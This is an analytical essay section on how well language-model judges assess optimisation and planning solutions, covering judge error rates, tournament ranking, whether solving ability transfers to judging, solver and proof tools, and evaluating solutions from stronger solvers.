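Suppose a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers, and each rejected answer is revised, with half the revisions coming out right. If only 20% of the answers were right initially, revision helps even if the judge also rejects every right answer. If 80% were right, revision helps only if the judge rejects fewer than 20% of the right ones. So a judge that helps a weak model can become harmful as the model improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

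Zhang and colleagues' results show something similar. They applied the rebuilt Opt-Verifier to the work of six versions of one language model, on about 3,000 problems each.

| Size of the model (billions of parameters) | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 213 | 1,199 | +986 |
| 3 | 278 | 972 | +694 |
| 7 | 801 | 1,103 | +302 |
| 14 | 860 | 966 | +106 |
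| 32 | 1,326 | 1,321 | −5 |
| 72 | 1,453 | 1,509 | +56 |

Across all six, the system made 511 of the 4,931 initially correct answers wrong, but it raised the total correct to 7,070. Nearly all of the gain came from the smaller models, and some of it may have little to do with judging. If a 14-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, as in another of their experiments, the smallest models benefited from having a larger model redo their answers, and they would have benefited in the same way from a checker that rejected everything.

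Liu and colleagues tested the solution check by removing it from the original system. The share of problems solved fell from 96.5% to 91.8% on one set of elementary problems, and from 45% to 41% on a set of industrial ones. The check therefore helped their system, despite its doubtful precision.

A judge needs to be more accurate when a search has to choose among many solutions. In a knockout tournament of 32 solutions where a judge decides each match, the best solution has to win five times in a row. This happens 24% of the time if the judge's pairwise accuracy is 75%, 47% of the time at 86% (about the accuracy in *OpenDeepThink*), and 77% of the time at 95%. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so when the best solution loses, the winner may be almost as good.

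*OpenDeepThink* has the judge make many comparisons among the solutions instead of running a knockout. It then estimates the solutions' strengths by finding the values that best explain all the results, as rating systems do for chess players. A solution that loses one comparison by bad luck can recover in the others. The method works well against the judge's random errors but not against consistent ones, such as a preference for tours with a neat outline.

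In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) used database queries and mathematics problems to measure how accurate a judge must be for search to help. Elaborate search methods did significantly better than having the judge rank a set of finished answers only when the judge was at least 90% accurate. The language models they tested as judges were less accurate than that. The threshold may be different for plans and tours, where some wrong choices add more to the cost than others.

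A search doesn't need a judge for finished tours and plans, because a program can check their validity and calculate their cost exactly. Lyria's search would have lost nothing by using tour length as its score. A judge could be useful earlier in the search, when the program has only part of a plan and must estimate the cost of completing it, as the heuristic does in A*. It could also help decide when to stop, by judging whether the best solution so far is optimal. A false "yes" would end the search too soon, which is worse than the time wasted by a false "no", so the judge should require strong evidence before calling a solution optimal.

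## Whether a model that finds optimal solutions can also judge them

An evaluator can judge a solution by solving the same instance and comparing the two costs. Someone who has already found the six-action plan for Sussman's anomaly can reject the eight-action plan without studying its steps. Researchers have tested AI models much more on finding optimal solutions than on judging solutions. The results on finding solutions are useful here only if skill at solving carries over to judging.

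### When the evaluator finds nothing cheaper

Suppose the solution being judged has cost C and the evaluator's own solution has cost S. If S is lower than C and a program has confirmed that the evaluator's solution is valid, the verdict "not optimal" is correct, even if S is itself above the optimum. If S is equal to or higher than C, the comparison shows only that the evaluator did not find a better solution, so the verdict "optimal" is only as reliable as the evaluator's ability to find optimal solutions.

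With this check in place, the evaluator never rejects an optimal solution, so all its mistakes are suboptimal solutions that it accepts. Let d be the share of suboptimal solutions for which it finds something cheaper. If half the solutions in a test are optimal,

accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

With d = 20%, accuracy is 60%, but only 56% of the solutions the evaluator accepts are optimal, little better than the 50% it started with.

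The value of d depends on both the gap and the solver's skill. A mediocre solver can catch large inefficiencies but will miss small ones, as people do when they check a tour by drawing their own.

Without a validity check, an invalid solution can appear to have a low cost. Bohnet and colleagues list such cases from their tests of Gemini 3 Pro as a planner. On a problem that needs 1,614 actions, the model gave an invalid plan of 16. That mistake is easy to spot, but on another problem its invalid plan had 703 actions where 705 were needed. An evaluator that took 703 as the optimal cost would have rejected an optimal plan. At least ten invalid plans in the same set had the optimal number of actions, so a model can get C* right without producing a valid plan.

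Models also miscalculate the cost of their own solutions. Tso and colleagues recalculated every cost and found that each of their six models had misreported the cost on 20 to 34 of 200 tasks. The median error in those cases ranged from 4% to 21% by model, larger than many of the gaps an evaluator has to detect. A program should therefore calculate both costs.

### How often Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan

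Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a problem. The model could reason at length but had no tools. The prompt asked for a correct plan, not the shortest one, although the example plan was optimal. For comparison, the planner LAMA-2011 had 60 seconds per problem.

| What grows | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
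|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower height, with one target block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything ("Grand Challenge") | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Number of towers, with one target block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with two target blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". This is true of the first two rows, where every valid plan the model found was optimal, including one of 619 actions. But the model found no valid plan for most of the problems in those sets.

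The claim doesn't hold for the other two rows. With one target block in each tower, 5 of the 14 valid plans were 0.3% to 70% longer than optimal. The other 9 were optimal, and the often-quoted 21% is their share of all 43 problems. With two target blocks in each tower, 5 of the 18 valid plans were optimal, or 10% of the 50 problems, and most of the other 13 were 24% to 35% longer than optimal. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets, but in these detailed results 33% and 36% of the plans were valid.

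Gemini 3 Pro probably did better with one target block per tower because the obvious procedure is then optimal: it can uncover each target block in turn and stack it in its new place, without choosing between alternatives. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the optimal plan, which Bohnet and colleagues take as a sign that it works through the problem step by step. With two target blocks in a tower, the optimal plan moves some of them straight from the old tower to the new one, and putting them on the table first takes more actions. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro falls back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. LAMA found optimal plans for the problems with eight and ten towers, where Gemini 3 Pro's plans were 31% and 25% longer than optimal.

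A model can therefore find an optimal plan by following a good routine, without considering whether a shorter one exists. If it judged a plan by solving the problem itself and comparing lengths, it would accept any plan no longer than its own. On the 50 problems with two target blocks per tower, comparison with Gemini 3 Pro's own plans would have revealed that a plan 20% longer than optimal was too long in only 6 cases, and a plan 40% longer in 17.

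Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems as puzzles about a network. Blocks became nodes in chains, the table became a node from which the chains hang, and the hand became a node that can hold one other node. The four actions became ways of attaching and detaching nodes, so every plan kept its length. The model found 14 optimal solutions to the disguised Grand Challenge, nearly as many as before, which suggests it wasn't relying only on familiar words. When each tower had one target block, it gave 13 valid answers to the disguised problems, at least seven of which were exactly two actions too long. A judge that relied on such answers would miss plans with this gap, the smallest possible, but catch most plans with larger ones.

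### Other tests of solving

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 tasks and GPT-5 for 205. The best of three conventional planners, each given 30 minutes per task, solved 234. Any valid plan counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues report the plans' lengths but not how far they were above the optimum. They write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan has to be optimal.

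They report that in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. Suppose ten blocks form one tower and the goal is the same tower with the top two blocks swapped. Taking the tower apart takes 18 actions, and so does rebuilding it. Putting only the top two blocks on the table and restacking them in the new order takes eight. The first plan is valid, but at 36 actions it has a gap of 350%. A judge that used this method as its standard would accept any plan of up to 36 actions.

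Models that find valid solutions often fail to find optimal ones, and this is even clearer in business problems. As described earlier, GPT-5.2's vehicle routes were usually valid but never optimal. Facility location involves deciding which depots to open and which customers each should serve. On average, 85% of the six models' answers were valid, and one model's answers were always valid, but no answer was optimal. The median gap was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for vehicle routing. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models follow sensible rules, such as opening cheap depots and assigning customers to nearby ones, which give good solutions but not the best.

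Their figures can also be used to estimate how often a model could have judged a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. This comparison shows that the given solution is suboptimal only if the model's own solution is valid and closer to the optimum. The table gives the share of all attempts, averaged over the six models, that were valid and within a given distance of the optimum. This is roughly the share of solutions at that distance that the models would have identified as suboptimal.

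| Problem | Gap of 0.1% | Gap of 1% | Gap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | 43% | 52% | 67% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 34% | 34% | 53% |
| Facility location | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| Vehicle routing | 0% | 3% | 17% |

An evaluator could improve on this by solving each instance several times and keeping the lowest-cost valid solution. If the attempts were independent, five of them would raise the chance of finding an optimal solution from 23% to about 73%. They probably aren't independent, because a model that follows the same rule each time will repeat the same mistake.

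### Does skill at solving carry over?

These figures assume that the evaluator uses its full skill at solving when it judges, but Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models often don't. They had models answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, and pick the better of two answers to the same questions. The models picked the wrong answer on about 15% to 35% of the questions they had solved correctly, while random guessing would get 50% wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute this to models solving less well when asked to judge.

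The same study also suggests that some solving ability carries over to judging. Models that solved more questions judged better on average, and all of them judged with about 95% accuracy when they received the correct answer. Training a small model to solve each question before judging the two answers raised its accuracy on four benchmarks from 67% to 73%. An experimenter can try something similar without training by having the evaluator solve the instance before it sees the solution to be judged.

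*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports a stronger link between solving and judging, but it may be misleading. GPT-4 and GPT-5 solved mathematics problems and separately looked for the first wrong step in written solutions to them. On the harder set, GPT-5 judged 71% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 25% when it hadn't. However, the two models judged 73% to 97% of the correct solutions correctly, but only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. If the written solutions to easy problems were more often correct, a judge that approved nearly everything would show the same link. The scoring may also have been too harsh. In one published example, GPT-4 described the right error but gave a step number that was one too high, perhaps because the labels counted steps from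 zero.

Solving planning problems and judging plans may draw on different abilities. Huang and colleagues analysed small open models' answers to ACPBench's open-ended questions and found that two abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. The first is following individual actions and their effects. The second is reasoning about all possible plans, such as whether any plan can reach a certain state or which facts every plan must make true along the way. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second.

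Someone can find a plan by following actions one at a time, but the claim that no shorter plan exists is about every possible plan. If finding plans and recognising optimal ones are separate abilities, models could get much better at finding plans without getting better at recognising optimal ones. However, Huang and colleagues didn't ask about optimality, and their result may not apply to leading models, which are much larger.

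An evaluator could also estimate C* from the problem description without solving the problem. Debnath and colleagues gave a language model labelled problems from other domains and asked it to estimate the difficulty of new ones. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the true optimal length, compared with 0.80 for counting the goals that a plan still has to achieve and 0.93 for a standard planning heuristic. A high rank correlation also doesn't make the estimates accurate enough to judge a plan. If every estimate were twice the true length, the correlation would be perfect, but the evaluator would accept plans with a gap of up to 100%.

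To test whether skill at solving carries over to judging, an experimenter can have a model solve each instance in one run and judge a solution to it in another. The instances that the model solves optimally are the most informative. The model could judge any solution to these correctly by comparing the solution's cost with that of its own, so a mistake means that it didn't use its ability to solve the instance. The experimenter should compare these instances with unsolved ones of the same size and optimality gap, because large instances are harder both to solve and to judge.

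### Text, code and exact solvers

What a score means depends heavily on the evaluator's tools:

| Evaluator | Basis for "not optimal" | Basis for "optimal" | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text | A cheaper solution it worked out | Failure to find one, or an argument that none exists | Skill at solving or judging |
| Writes and runs code | A cheaper solution its program found | A complete search if the instance is small, otherwise failure to find one | Choosing a suitable method and programming it correctly |
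| Calls an exact solver | The solver's solution | The solver's proof | Describing the problem correctly and reading the result |

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, compared reasoning in text with calling a solver on the same tours of four to nine cities. DeepSeek-R1 found the optimal tour 35% of the time in text and 82% of the time when it wrote code that passed the problem to the solver Gurobi. But on graph colouring, the same model solved every instance in text and 91% with the solver.

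These models are now old, but newer work also favours using solvers. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes models as "largely ineffective" at constrained optimisation by internal reasoning, and has them write solver code instead. That description is too sweeping for some types of problem, since GPT-5.2-pro found optimal schedules for 70% of Tso and colleagues' job-shop tasks without tools.

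A model that writes code without calling a solver may have no proof that its solution is optimal. In *FrontierOR* (2026), models wrote their own algorithms for large optimisation problems. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5, relied less on direct calls to a solver and more often wrote local search, which improves a solution by small changes. The models tested came within 1% of the reference on 4% to 39% of the large instances, depending on the model, in no more time than Gurobi took. Local search can't prove that a solution is optimal because it gives no lower bound.

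Ranking solutions is trivial for an evaluator with an exact solver, as long as the solver finishes and the evaluator has described the problem correctly. The test then measures whether the evaluator calls the solver when it should and whether it describes the problem correctly. The problem's wording can affect how well the evaluator describes it. When Duchnowski and colleagues presented the TSP as an everyday problem, such as seating diplomats around a table, GPT-4o's success with the solver fell from 86% to an average of 49%.

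If the problem description leaves out a rule, the solver may return invalid solutions, but a validity check will catch them. An extra rule is more dangerous, because the solver may return a valid solution that costs more than the true optimum, along with a proof that it is optimal for the problem as described. The evaluator will then accept suboptimal solutions as optimal. Only a valid solution that costs less than the supposed optimum will reveal the mistake.

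The evaluator also has to understand what the solver reports when time runs out. If the lower bound is still below the cost of the best solution found, as for the open job-shop instances, the evaluator should answer that it is not yet known whether that solution is optimal.

Models can now also help prove lower bounds. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics for 13 planning domains and prove each heuristic admissible, so that A* returns only optimal plans. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, so nobody has to rely on the model to judge whether they are correct. A* can use each heuristic on new problems in its domain without calling the model again.

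One of these heuristics is for a passenger lift. It counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, one passenger waits at floor 2 and another at floor 3, and both want to go to floor 4. The lower bound is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 actions. Visiting floors 2, 3 and 4 in order also takes seven actions: three moves, two boardings and two exits. An evaluator with this bound can therefore judge the plan optimal without searching for a better one.

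With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while the leading optimal planner Scorpion solved 221. An evaluator would still have no proven optimum to compare with for the more than two thirds of tasks that remained unsolved.

### When the author is the stronger solver

Judging a solution by solving the problem oneself works worst when the solution comes from a better solver than the evaluator. The evaluator will then rarely find a lower-cost solution, so it will accept almost everything.

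Suppose a strong solver plans depot locations, and 80% of its solutions are optimal while the rest are 1% too expensive. The models in Tso and colleagues' study would have caught about 2% of the suboptimal ones. Acceptance by such an evaluator would raise the probability that a solution is optimal from 80% to 80.3%. The evaluator's accuracy would also be about 80%, but this reflects the solver's skill, since an evaluator that accepted every solution would do about as well.

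A weaker evaluator can still compare two of the author's solutions, because this only requires adding up the costs of each. It can also look for small improvements to the author's solution. For example, a few 2-opt exchanges might shorten a tour that the evaluator could never have found by itself.

An evaluator can confirm that a solution is optimal by asking its author for a lower bound and checking the argument. Following a short argument, such as the one for Sussman's anomaly, is easier than discovering it. For harder problems the proof may be very long, but a program can check it if the author writes it in a formal language, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Lean. If the author can't supply a proof, the evaluator should be allowed to answer "no cheaper solution found" instead of "optimal".
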